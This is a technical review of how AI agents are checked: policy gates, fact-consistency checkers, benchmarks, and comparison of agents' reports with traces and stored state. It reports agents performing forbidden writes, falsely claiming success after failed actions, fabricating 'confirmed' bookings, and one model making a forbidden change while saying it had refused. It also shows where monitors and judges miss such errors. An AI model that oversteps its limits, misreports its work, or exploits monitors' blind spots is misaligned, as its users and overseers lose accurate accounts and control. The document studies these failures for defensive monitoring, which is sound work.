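Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and software component the agent could act on, or which branches were protected. They had the products' checkers judge the recorded actions again, with and without the sentence.

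| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold alone wouldn't normally achieve. The sentence stating the limits helped the agents even more. When the agents reran all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none attempted a forbidden action. But the researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, whereas a real user might forget an important limit.

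Codex's checker rates an action's authorisation and risk separately, and it sometimes approved forbidden actions even when it rated their authorisation as low. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually with the explanation that the effect was small or reversible. If a company wants its limits to hold for minor actions too, the checker has to block any action with a low authorisation rating, whatever its risk rating.

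Precise wording also helps when the rules are general. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested decision models, which answer fixed questions with probabilities and generate no text. The models checked 2,643 synthetic tool calls against rules such as "permanently deletes data". With one-sentence definitions, a leading model, Jev 1.14, detected 89.3% of rule violations on held-out cases but also flagged 30.6% of harmless actions. It checked each action against 23 rules, so even a 2.5% false positive rate per rule caused many false alarms. After Beno added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, detection rose to 98.2% and the share of harmless actions flagged fell to 4.8%.

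Replacing the command names in the examples with general descriptions barely affected detection by the strongest models, so these models were learning where each boundary lay, not just matching words. Beno's company is building a product of this kind. Other models wrote and labelled the cases using the same fuller boundaries, so some "misses" under the short definitions may have been reasonable readings of a vague rule.

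Getting users to set limits in advance is harder. In Yan's experiment, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. This group's rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

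### Combining a model with checks of the record

Customer service policies already state many of their limits, so a check can divide the work between code and a model. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a decision gate, called JevAct, that does this for the airline tasks. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into yes-or-no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and Python code that looks for violations in the records. During a conversation, the code handles dates, amounts and other stored facts, while a decision model called Kev answers questions about what the customer said:

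```
before a write:
  run the code on the records and the proposed call
  for each question:  count the answer as "no" only if P(yes) ≤ 0.05
  flag the call if the code found a violation
                or the answers do not satisfy the rule
```

For a cancellation, one question is whether the customer asked to cancel this reservation or only asked about it. The gate counts the answer as "yes" even if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 0.10. Auto mode's fast filter has the opposite bias, because it is instructed to block when in doubt.

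The low threshold produces few false alarms and many misses. On 260 labelled airline writes, Kev's answers flagged 2 of the 159 correct calls and 32 of the 101 incorrect ones. A better model could catch only some of the rest, because 42 of the incorrect calls violated none of the compiled questions, which covered the airline's policy. Those calls were wrong because they didn't match what the customer wanted.

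A single run of the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent gives a rough idea of what each part contributes.

| Check before each write | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Return every write once without checking it | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |

The last two rows differ by only two of the 50 tasks, so most of the measured gain came from the code. Returning writes at random helped another agent, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the full gate did, so that agent may have benefited mainly from a second chance to think. On the airline tasks, the share completed in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for the other two.

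JevAct also runs a check when an agent gives up, which a gate on writes can't do. In the telecom tasks, it intercepts a transfer to a human, or a message that nothing more can be done, and looks for required troubleshooting steps that the agent hasn't tried. With both checks in place, all eight agents completed more telecom tasks in all three runs, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The gain disappeared in a test with a different simulated customer. The researchers switched this check off for the airline tasks because it flagged 26% of the transfers in runs that had otherwise succeeded.

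When the gate flags a call, the agent receives the reason and can revise the call. It gets two revisions for a write and one for a hand-off, and its next proposal then runs unchecked. This prevents a mistaken gate from blocking the agent forever, but an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden cancellation can eventually carry it out. Auto mode prompts a person at the equivalent point. An airline could instead make the code's findings binding and let the agent override only Kev's answers, since the code is meant to report a violation only when the records prove it.

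## Checking a statement against its source

A gate can't catch a false reason for refusing a cancellation. Suppose an agent sends the customer this message: "Your ticket is economy class, and you booked it on 3 May without insurance. I can't cancel it because you have already flown the first leg. I'm sorry about the trouble." The reservation record confirms the class, the date and the lack of insurance, but shows that both flights are still to come. A consistency checker should accept most of this message and flag the reason as false.

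### One message, step by step

The checker first splits the message into claims that it can judge separately. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had a language model do this in five steps. It split each sentence into single statements, replaced pronouns with names, restored missing links of time, cause or comparison, added context, and revised each claim so that evidence could settle it. By this method, the message contains five claims:

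1. The customer's ticket is economy class.
2. The customer booked the ticket on 3 May.
3. The customer has no insurance for the ticket.
4. The customer has flown the first leg.
5. The agent can't cancel the ticket because the customer has flown the first leg.

The apology isn't on the list because no record could support or contradict it.

Next, the checker looks for the passage relevant to each claim. The reservation record covers the first three claims, and the flight records cover the fourth. Checking the fifth also requires the cancellation policy. For other messages, the source might be a contract, a web page or the agent's own trace. If the checker misses the right passage, a well-documented claim will look unsupported.

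The checker then decides whether the passage entails the claim. A passage entails a claim if anyone with ordinary background knowledge who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. A passage can also contradict a claim, as the flight records do here, or leave it open. Most checkers label both contradicted and open claims as unsupported. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) uses this label even for claims that happen to be true.

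The simplest way to combine the answers is to take a proportion:

```
score = supported claims / checkable claims = 3 / 5 = 0.6
```

This score depends on how the splitter divided the message. If it had merged the last two claims, the same message would have scored 3/4. The score also gives the ticket class as much weight as the reason for the refusal. Niwa and colleagues found that only a quarter of 1,913 claims from model-written answers directly answered the question. All six models they tested judged these claims less accurately than the supplementary ones. For a message to a customer, it is safer to require every claim to pass.

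If a claim fails, the system can hold the message, show it with a warning, or rewrite it. Rewriting requires more than a pass-or-fail verdict, so *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained checkers to return the evidence, the type of error, an explanation and a corrected sentence. The error types include swapped names, reversed causes, and forecasts restated as facts, such as "The company grew" where the source only predicted growth. On 519 test samples, the checkers identified the error type with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 92%, compared with 65% for the best general model. But the same process had inserted the errors in both the training and test samples. On FRANK, a set of summaries with expert labels, the checkers scored about 77% and GPT-5 scored 76.5%.

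Correcting one sentence may not be enough. If the checker changes the airline message to say that neither flight has departed, the message no longer gives a reason for the refusal, and the agent has to go back to the policy to find the real reason.

### From trained classifiers to decision models

Researchers first built these checkers to find errors in automatic summaries. FactCC (2020) was a classifier that learned from summaries with deliberately inserted errors. SummaC (2022) used a general entailment model to compare every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, describe how its basic version turned the results into one score:

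```
for each summary sentence s:
    best(s) = highest entailment score that any document sentence gives s
score = average of best(s) over all summary sentences
```

This works poorly when a claim depends on two separate passages, like the airline agent's reason for refusing. AlignScore (2023) compared claims with longer chunks of text, using a model trained on several related tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection. MiniCheck (2024) again used synthetic errors, this time written by large language models. Its 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

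In 2026, several companies released decision models, the kind that Beno tested as a policy gate. To check a claim, a developer gives the model the document, the claim and a question such as "Does the document support the claim?" For a yes-or-no question, the model returns a single probability (*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, 2026).

Some of these models are ordinary language models underneath. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3*, for example, is an adapted version of the open model Qwen3.5-9B. A language model gives every possible next token a score. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes how Nimble keeps only the scores of the codes that stand for the allowed answers. If "supported" scores 3.0 and "unsupported" scores 1.0, then:

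```
P(supported) = e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^1.0) = 0.88
```

The developer compares a number with a threshold instead of interpreting a written verdict. But an answer in a valid format can still be wrong, as *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) points out. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports a test that swapped the option names "yes" and "no" but kept the definitions in place. Jev, a commercial decision model, had relied so heavily on the names that its score for ranking cases correctly fell from 0.815 to 0.581, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

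Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first days after Jev's release in September 2026. They found no sign that the new interface itself makes a model more accurate than reading the same kind of probability from an ordinary language model. The clear gains were in speed and cost. Most studies that timed single requests to Jev found a median response time between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, fast enough to check each claim before a customer sees the message.

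### LLM-AggreFact in November 2026

The main public test of this task is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The claims come from news and meeting summaries, long answers to questions, Wikipedia articles and other texts. The test portion contains 29,320 claims. The leaderboard score is the unweighted average of a model's balanced accuracy on each of the 11 datasets.

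On 15 November 2026, decision models had the five highest averages on the leaderboard, from 78.5 for d1-ultra to 79.45 for nimble-v4-max. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51 for a system that combines several models, with a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53, so the test can't distinguish that system from the best single model.

The average hides large differences between datasets. The leading systems score around 90 on REVEAL, which contains steps from models' reasoning, but only 59 to 61 on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions. WiCE's 358 claims also count as much as RAGTruth's 16,371, because each dataset contributes one eleventh of the final score.

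### Combining three readers

GauntletScore first identifies what a claim asserts and divides it into parts. It then turns each part into a question with a fixed set of answers and sends it to separate models, called readers. Readers A and B are commercial decision models that check every claim. The system adds Reader C, a slower general-purpose model, unless A and B both find the claim supported with high confidence. A and B settled 20% of the test claims without C, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right.

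The system stores every answer with its source and combines the answers by a fixed Bayesian rule. It starts at even odds and multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. Suppose one answer makes support four times as likely relative to non-support, and another makes it three times as likely:

```
odds = 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 to 1        P(supported) = 12/13 = 92%
```

GauntletScore caps each factor so that no single answer can dominate, and it counts evidence from a shared origin only once. A contradiction has no effect unless two readers agree on it, and a claim passes only if all its parts pass.

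Hobbs and Hinson also scored each reader alone. On all the test claims, GauntletScore beat Reader A by 1.66 points and Reader B by 2.17. They ran Reader C on a sample of 2,992 claims, where it scored 79.6 against GauntletScore's 80.0, a difference that chance could explain. One strong model therefore achieved most of the accuracy alone. GauntletScore also records how it reached each verdict, and it rejects fewer supported claims than Reader C does.

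GauntletScore's biggest gain over Reader A came on the dataset of long news articles with summaries of several sentences, where it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries and Reader A caught 21. It was right on 15 items that Reader A got wrong, and in eight of them, reading the summary one sentence at a time exposed a single wrong detail. Gharsallah and colleagues reached a similar result by inserting more and more errors into correct answers, beginning with a changed date. RAGAS, a tool that splits an answer into claims and compares them with a reference answer, tracked how much worse the answers became better than language models that judged the whole answer.

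Splitting a statement can make a checker reject claims that the source supports. On WiCE, which contains Wikipedia claims and their cited pages, GauntletScore accepted 71% of supported claims, compared with 88% for Reader A. It often rejected fair paraphrases or objected to trivial missing details. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, froze the system before the test and released its verdicts, so others can check the score. They keep the readers' identities and the system's code private, so others can't rerun it.

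### What the error rates mean for 1,000 claims

As with gates, the share of flags that are false alarms depends on how common the errors are. Vectara runs a leaderboard for models that summarise a supplied document. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026, hallucination rates there ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% among the latest releases of four developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI). GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, so newer models weren't consistently better. A summary counts as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported claim, so the rate per claim should be lower. Vectara measures these rates with its own checking model, so they also include that model's mistakes.

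Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims and 50 of them are unsupported. Readers A and B each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. At those rates:

```
unsupported claims caught:     50 × 0.67 = 33.5
unsupported claims that pass:  50 × 0.33 = 16.5
supported claims flagged:     950 × 0.11 = 104.5
```

The check raises about 138 flags, and only 34 of them, or 24%, point to a real problem. Even so, unsupported claims make up 1.9% of the claims that pass, down from 5% of the original text.

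The stricter options catch a few more unsupported claims but raise many more false alarms. This table applies the rates from the 2,992-claim sample to the same 1,000 claims.

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught (of 50) | Supported claims flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A or B | 34 | 105 | 24% |
| GauntletScore | 39 | 166 | 19% |
| Reader C | 40 | 193 | 17% |

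Reader C catches about six more unsupported claims than Reader A, but also flags about 90 more supported ones. Using Reader C could be worthwhile if an automatic retry handles each flag, but probably not if a person has to read them all.

False alarms also add up within a message. If a checker accepts each supported claim with a probability of 0.89 and its errors are independent, it accepts all the claims in an accurate five-claim message only 56% of the time (0.89⁵). Requiring every claim to pass would then hold back 44% of such messages. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a checker still needs a much lower false alarm rate for long messages than for single claims.

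These rates are averages, and the rates on a particular company's documents may be very different. Reader A caught 79% of unsupported claims on RAGTruth but only 37% on the long news summaries.

### Choosing a threshold

A model that returns a probability lets the developer choose how strict to be. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker accepts a claim when support is more likely than not. Raising the threshold to 0.9 stops more unsupported claims but also flags more supported ones.

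The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the source supports a claim, M the cost of passing an unsupported claim, and F the cost of flagging a supported one. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)M, and flagging it has an expected cost of pF. Accepting is the cheaper choice when:

```
(1 − p) × M  ≤  p × F        which means        p  ≥  M / (M + F)
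```

The threshold should be 0.9 if telling a customer something unsupported is nine times as bad as a needless retry, and 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Two models with almost the same balanced accuracy can make this trade-off differently. Do Rosario and Atef tested Jev and the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development data.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
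|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, average over 11 datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims passed (of 198) | 46 | 28 |
| Supported claims flagged (of 297) | 54 | 79 |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Jev still had the higher overall accuracy, 79.8% against 78.4%, because it accepts claims more readily and most of the claims were supported. A developer who compared only accuracy might choose Jev for its price without noticing that it lets through more unsupported claims.

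The cost formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. Of the claims that Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, annotators had marked 29% as supported. Tang and Zheng found that such errors vary from task to task, and that a correction fitted on a few examples doesn't always carry over to others. Developers should therefore set the threshold using labelled claims from their own documents.

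A checker can also leave doubtful claims undecided. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only Jev's most confident verdicts, it passed 2.1% of the unsupported claims it judged, but it judged only 35% of all claims, so something else has to handle the rest. When they sent the doubtful claims to Astra, accuracy was about the same as using Astra alone, at a third of the cost. But sending the same share of claims at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence helped little in choosing which claims to send. Both models were wrong on 66 claims, about three times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent.

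Commercial products offer the same control in the form of a grounding threshold. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* describes a service that scores a model's output against a reference text, then rejects or flags anything below the developer's threshold. It recommends higher thresholds for safety-critical uses, lower ones for creative work, and a second language model to judge outputs that involve complex reasoning. But it suggests no threshold values and gives no error rates, so a developer can't tell how many supported answers a given threshold would block.

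AWS also recommends running the check before an agent saves anything to long-term memory. If the airline agent saves the false note that a customer has flown her first leg, another agent may read it the next day and treat it as a fact. The check would then miss the error, because the second agent's reply would agree with its source. AWS also suggests storing each memory with its grounding score and, after a failed check, marking everything the agent saved in that session for another review.

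### What the labels depend on

All these error rates assume that the human labels are correct. That assumption is least certain for a dataset like ExpertQA, where the best systems all score about 60%. The claims may be hard, or other annotators might have labelled many of them differently, and one can't tell which from the scores. Many labels also depend on how strictly the annotator reads "supported". For example, reasonable people could disagree about whether "the flight left shortly after noon" supports "the flight left at about 12:15".

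Niwa and colleagues argue that a benchmark should also specify the date of each judgement, the role of each claim in the answer, and the sources that count as evidence. They built a Japanese benchmark that records all three, using questions about misleading information from social media. The answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. For example, the claim that a company sells a certain app might be true in January and false in June, so a checker that isn't given the intended date can be marked wrong for a correct answer.

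Scores also fell when models had to find the relevant content in longer texts or in several sources. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when models had to choose the source themselves. All four open models did worse when they saw the question and full answer around a claim. A leaderboard score from short, preselected passages may therefore overstate how well a checker will work on a company's whole document store.

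Three annotators judged each claim in the Japanese benchmark, and a label of "supported" or "refuted" overrode "not enough information". A claim could therefore count as supported when only one annotator had found evidence for it. This rule makes sense because one person may find a page that the others missed, but it also lets one person's generous reading decide the label. When two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, all the labels agreed on 94% of them. Their task was easier than the original one because they received the passage that had settled each claim.

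Another problem is that models may have seen public labels in training. Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that they can't rule this out for their readers, and it can't be ruled out for any system on the leaderboard either.

### Checking without a source

When a checker has no document to compare a claim with, it can prompt the model with the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned but give different answers when it is guessing. SelfCheckGPT (2023) applies this idea by sampling several answers to the same prompt and scoring how far they support the original one.

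Semantic entropy, another method, first groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital of France" count as the same answer. It then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

```
H = − Σ p(g) × ln p(g)       p(g) = share of answers in group g

10 answers split 5, 3 and 2:     H = 1.03
10 answers in the same group:    H = 0
```

A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

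*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents a less resource-intensive method, ConFactCheck. It picks out names, dates and other key facts in an answer, turns each into a question, and runs the questions through a model. In one example, a model's answer listed Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. Separate questions about the years produced 1978, 1986 and 2022, which exposed the mistake. If a new answer matches the original fact, the method also checks the probabilities of the leading candidate words and flags the fact if they are nearly equal.

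ConFactCheck and SelfCheckGPT had similar accuracy, but on one set of questions ConFactCheck needed about 4 model calls per answer, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. Neither was very reliable. For one of the models Gupta and colleagues tested, 54% of the answers were wrong, so ranking them at random would give an average precision of about 0.54, and ConFactCheck reached 0.71. These were small models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

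The method's main weakness is that it misses errors the model repeats in every sample, and more samples can't fix this. A model that has learned another airline's baggage allowance may give the same wrong figure ten times out of ten. The entropy is then zero and the error passes. Asking a different model helps only if that model doesn't share the mistake. Tang and Zheng cite a grading test in which, on the errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of other language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. Comparing a single answer with the baggage policy the airline has on file would reveal the mistake.

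## Checking an agent's account against its own records

An agent also makes claims about its own work, such as "I checked the sensor data" or "your refund has gone through". These claims can be checked against the trace of its actions.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse et al., 2026) gives an example from industrial maintenance. A user asked whether the water flow in a chiller had shown any anomalies during one week in 2020. One agent downloaded the sensor history and confirmed that it included the right sensor. A second agent ran the anomaly detector, which returned an empty result. A third agent, responsible for the summary, told the user that the detector had found anomalies. The answer looks like an ordinary finding, and only the empty result in the trace shows that it is wrong.

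### How errors start and spread

The test is still whether the source supports the claim, as with documents, but the evidence in a trace grows as the run goes on. Badave and colleagues define the evidence at step *t* as the tool results from all earlier steps:

```
E(t) = { result 1, result 2, ..., result t−1 }
```

Whatever the agent thinks or does at step *t* has to be consistent with the evidence it has by then, its task and its assigned role, so the order of steps matters. If an airline agent says at step 3 that a ticket is business class but first opens the reservation at step 5, a checker that searches the whole trace will find support that the agent didn't have when it spoke. The evidence also excludes the agent's own earlier messages, because otherwise a guess at step 2 could serve as evidence for the same guess at step 6.

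*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where an error can enter a run. In planning, the agent may assume something nobody told it, for example that the customer has insurance. In a tool call, it may invent an argument or put a value in the wrong field. When reading a result, the agent may distort or overlook part of it, for example by treating a future flight as already flown.

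Later steps then build on the error. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking flights through a browser. It clicked through the site without taking the page snapshots that would have shown whether the booking had worked. It then created two calendar events marked "confirmed", with a reservation number, and told the user that the booking was done. Correcting only the final message would leave the false events in the calendar.

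### How well models find errors in a run

Qiu and colleagues built HaluCheck, a test of whether models can detect such errors. For the agent part, they took real runs from five public collections and had language models insert errors, focusing on those that an ordinary format check would miss. The evaluation sample was balanced, so guessing would score about 50%.

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of 14 models on the English runs, at 72.4%. On the Chinese runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6%, and the other 13 models scored between 46% and 55%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 84% in both languages on a separate test of factual passages, where a model can use what it learned in training. That knowledge helps little in judging whether an agent read a particular tool result correctly.

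Models could answer "uncertain" for half a point, but they almost never did for agent runs. The highest rate was 2.2%, whereas GPT-5 Mini gave that answer for roughly half of the factual passages. A developer who sent only the runs marked "uncertain" to a person would therefore send very few.

Qiu and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered samples. This raised the models' scores on HaluCheck but lowered their scores on agent runs from another benchmark. Inserted errors may differ from those agents make on their own, but across the 14 models, HaluCheck scores correlated strongly with success at detecting natural errors.

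Badave and colleagues studied natural errors in Trajel, their dataset of 225 runs by several cooperating agents on 42 maintenance questions. Human reviewers found unsupported content in 153 of the 224 runs with complete labels. An LLM judge flagged 141 of those 153, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 runs in which reviewers found nothing wrong. Its balanced accuracy was about 71%, close to the best English result on HaluCheck. Its F1 score of 0.855 is higher, but flagging every run would have scored 0.812.

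The judge was much better at recognising some types of error than others.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Identified by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | The agent skips a required step, or claims one it never took | 78 of 95 |
| Factual | A claim contradicts the data | 50 of 65 |
| Scope | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 32 of 48 |
| Logical | A conclusion doesn't follow from its premises | 4 of 21 |
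| Referential | The agent refers to an earlier result or object that doesn't exist | 3 of 17 |

Nearly half of the faulty runs contained more than one type of error. The chiller run had two, because its summary described a failed step as complete and reported an anomaly that nobody had found. A checker can flag such a run for one error and miss the other, so a correct overall verdict doesn't mean the checker found everything that needs fixing.

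The low figures in the last two rows may be partly due to the judge's instructions. The prompt includes the question, an expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but has no separate place for tool results. Without those results, a model can't reliably tell whether the agent is citing something that exists. The prompt also defines some types differently from the researchers' own scheme. But the expected answer gave the judge help that a checker in a live service wouldn't have.

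Badave and colleagues found that a yes-or-no rating of whether the agent's reasoning was clear and justified was a stronger signal of errors. Errors appeared in 94% of runs that failed this rating and 9% of those that passed. The researchers recommend ratings like this for monitoring agents as they work. But the study's ratings came at the end of each run, and judging whether reasoning is justified overlaps heavily with judging whether it is supported. The result therefore doesn't show that a monitor could catch an error before the agent acted on it.

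### Confident endings

One common error is for an agent to report success after a tool has returned a failure. *HINTBench* (2026), a test of agent errors that involve no attacker, gives the example of an agent that uploads three of five files, fails to upload the other two, and then says that all five were uploaded.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 public tau2-bench runs for false claims of success. The agent ended by saying it had completed the request in 45% of failed runs in the airline domain, 48% in retail and 3% in telecom. The simulated customer in telecom can check the result independently, which may discourage false claims, but the domains also differ in other ways. The rate also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

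These percentages probably overstate how often agents misreport their actions. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its last message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" followed by a verb, and did not admit failure. That rule would include an agent that wrongly cancelled a protected ticket and then said it had cancelled it, even though the statement matches the trace.

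Advani then tested whether LLM judges could separate false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the best of five judge models scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. Three of the judges gave much higher completion ratings to runs that ended confidently than to runs that ended by admitting failure, regardless of what had happened in the database.

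A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, however. Like the judges, the classifier also relies on wording. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the run directly with the state of the system.

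### Checking that the record changed

A program can make that comparison immediately after a write. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the term "verification gap" for cases where an agent can't confirm something it needs to know before the next step. An agent that restarts a server, for example, shouldn't report success until the server's status is "running" again.

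Their system puts a wrapper around each tool. Before a call, the wrapper checks for missing arguments and missing approval. After the call, it reads the affected record up to five times at half-second intervals. For a bonus payment, the check works like this:

```
before the call:   the ledger has 2 entries
call:              submit_bonus_payment
after the call:    the ledger has 3 entries         → verified
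                   still 2 entries after 5 reads    → warning
```

The repeated reads allow for changes that take a moment to appear. If the count never changes, the agent receives a warning that the wrapper couldn't verify the payment.

The researchers tested the wrapper with seven models on simulated personnel and server tasks. With the wrapper, the agents stopped or gave a warning in 88% to 91% of hazardous cases, compared with 51% to 80% without it. They also completed 75% to 92% of the safe tasks. These figures combine all three checks, and only 24 of the 120 hazardous cases concerned verification, so the results provide little evidence of how much the check after the call helps.

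A new ledger entry shows that something happened, but not that the right employee received the right amount. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, therefore check a postcondition, a statement that should be true of the record once the action has worked. For an invoice, it is:

```
the row exists
and row.invoice_id = the invoice ID in the call
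and row.amount     = the amount in the call
```

A check that tested only whether the row existed would pass a row with the wrong amount. A developer has to write the postcondition for each action, because software can't infer the intended effect from the tool call alone.

The check only reads data, and it returns true, false or unknown. The "unknown" result matters when a tool call times out. The server may have carried out the action without its reply reaching the agent, or the change may not be visible yet. An agent that tries again without checking could pay the same invoice twice. In Mansoor and colleagues' system, the program waits and then checks the record. It repeats the call only if the check returns false, and attaches an identifier that lets the server recognise a duplicate.

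The test used two simulated tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, with injected faults. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicate effects fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. In a separate test, an agent that checked the record but never retried did about as well as one that did both, so most of the benefit came from the check. The remaining 20% shows that a check can read an outdated or incomplete record.

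Even a detailed postcondition covers only the parts of the system its author thought of. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an agent marks an invoice as paid, and an automatic database rule creates an extra notification. Every component reports success and the invoice has the right status, so a postcondition on the invoice passes.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measured how much damage such a narrow check can miss. On its main task, which concerned a record of a planned change, agents caused damage in 58 runs. In 21 of these, they left the record's status alone but altered other fields, such as the description or the implementation plan. The benchmark's own success test scored all 21 as successes, but comparing the whole stored state before and after each run revealed the damage. In 12 of 16 runs of another task, Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change and also said it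 had refused, so a reader of the transcript could easily have marked those runs as safe.

*StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, applies this idea when the agent says it has finished. A separate checking agent receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the first agent's messages or plan, so a confident closing message can't influence the check. The checking agent has to find and inspect the file or database that the task names. If something is missing, it sends the first agent back to fix it, up to three times.

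### Four ways to score the same run

Across 2,160 tau2-bench runs, Im compared methods that read the transcript with methods that use the stored result. The runs covered 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, each repeated three times for every combination of two agent models and four gate settings. Im scored every run with the benchmark's comparison of final databases, an LLM judge, the same judge with the policy added to its prompt, and a simple comparison of expected and observed writes.

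The judge, gpt-4.1-mini, evaluated each transcript twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's score on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark had failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark had passed. Because its verdicts rarely change, running this judge again or taking a majority vote over several calls would correct few of its mistakes.

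The benchmark can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs by hand without seeing any automatic verdict. For each run, they decided whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and been right to make or withhold a write. They then discussed the 62 runs they disagreed on. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, the benchmark matched their verdict on the task in 82% of runs, and the judge matched it in 58%.

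The annotators found 11 runs with a forbidden write. The original judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. It had worked from shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with complete ones and added two stronger models.

| Scoring method | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong write decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
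| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Expected and observed writes | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's final database | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The 53 wrong decisions in the third column include the 11 forbidden writes, along with required writes that never happened and writes with the wrong content or timing.

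Giving gpt-4.1-mini complete transcripts barely changed its results, so missing text doesn't explain its leniency. Advani's finding about confident endings is a more likely explanation, though Im didn't test it. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better, but it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes (95% Wilson interval 28% to 79%).

Adding the policy made Sol a stricter judge but did not make it better at telling good runs from bad. With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct. An airline that used it to find runs for human review would have to review most of its good conversations along with the bad ones.

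Judging policy compliance was hard for people too. The two annotators agreed on only 65% of runs at first, and on 74% after they clarified the criterion. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched their final labels in 69% of runs, and no automatic method did better.

### Comparing expected and observed writes

The simplest method in the table reduces Im's four labels for write decisions, such as "missed action", to a pass or a fail:

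```
expected = the answer key for this task contains a write
observed = the trace contains a write that returned no error

pass the run if expected = observed
```

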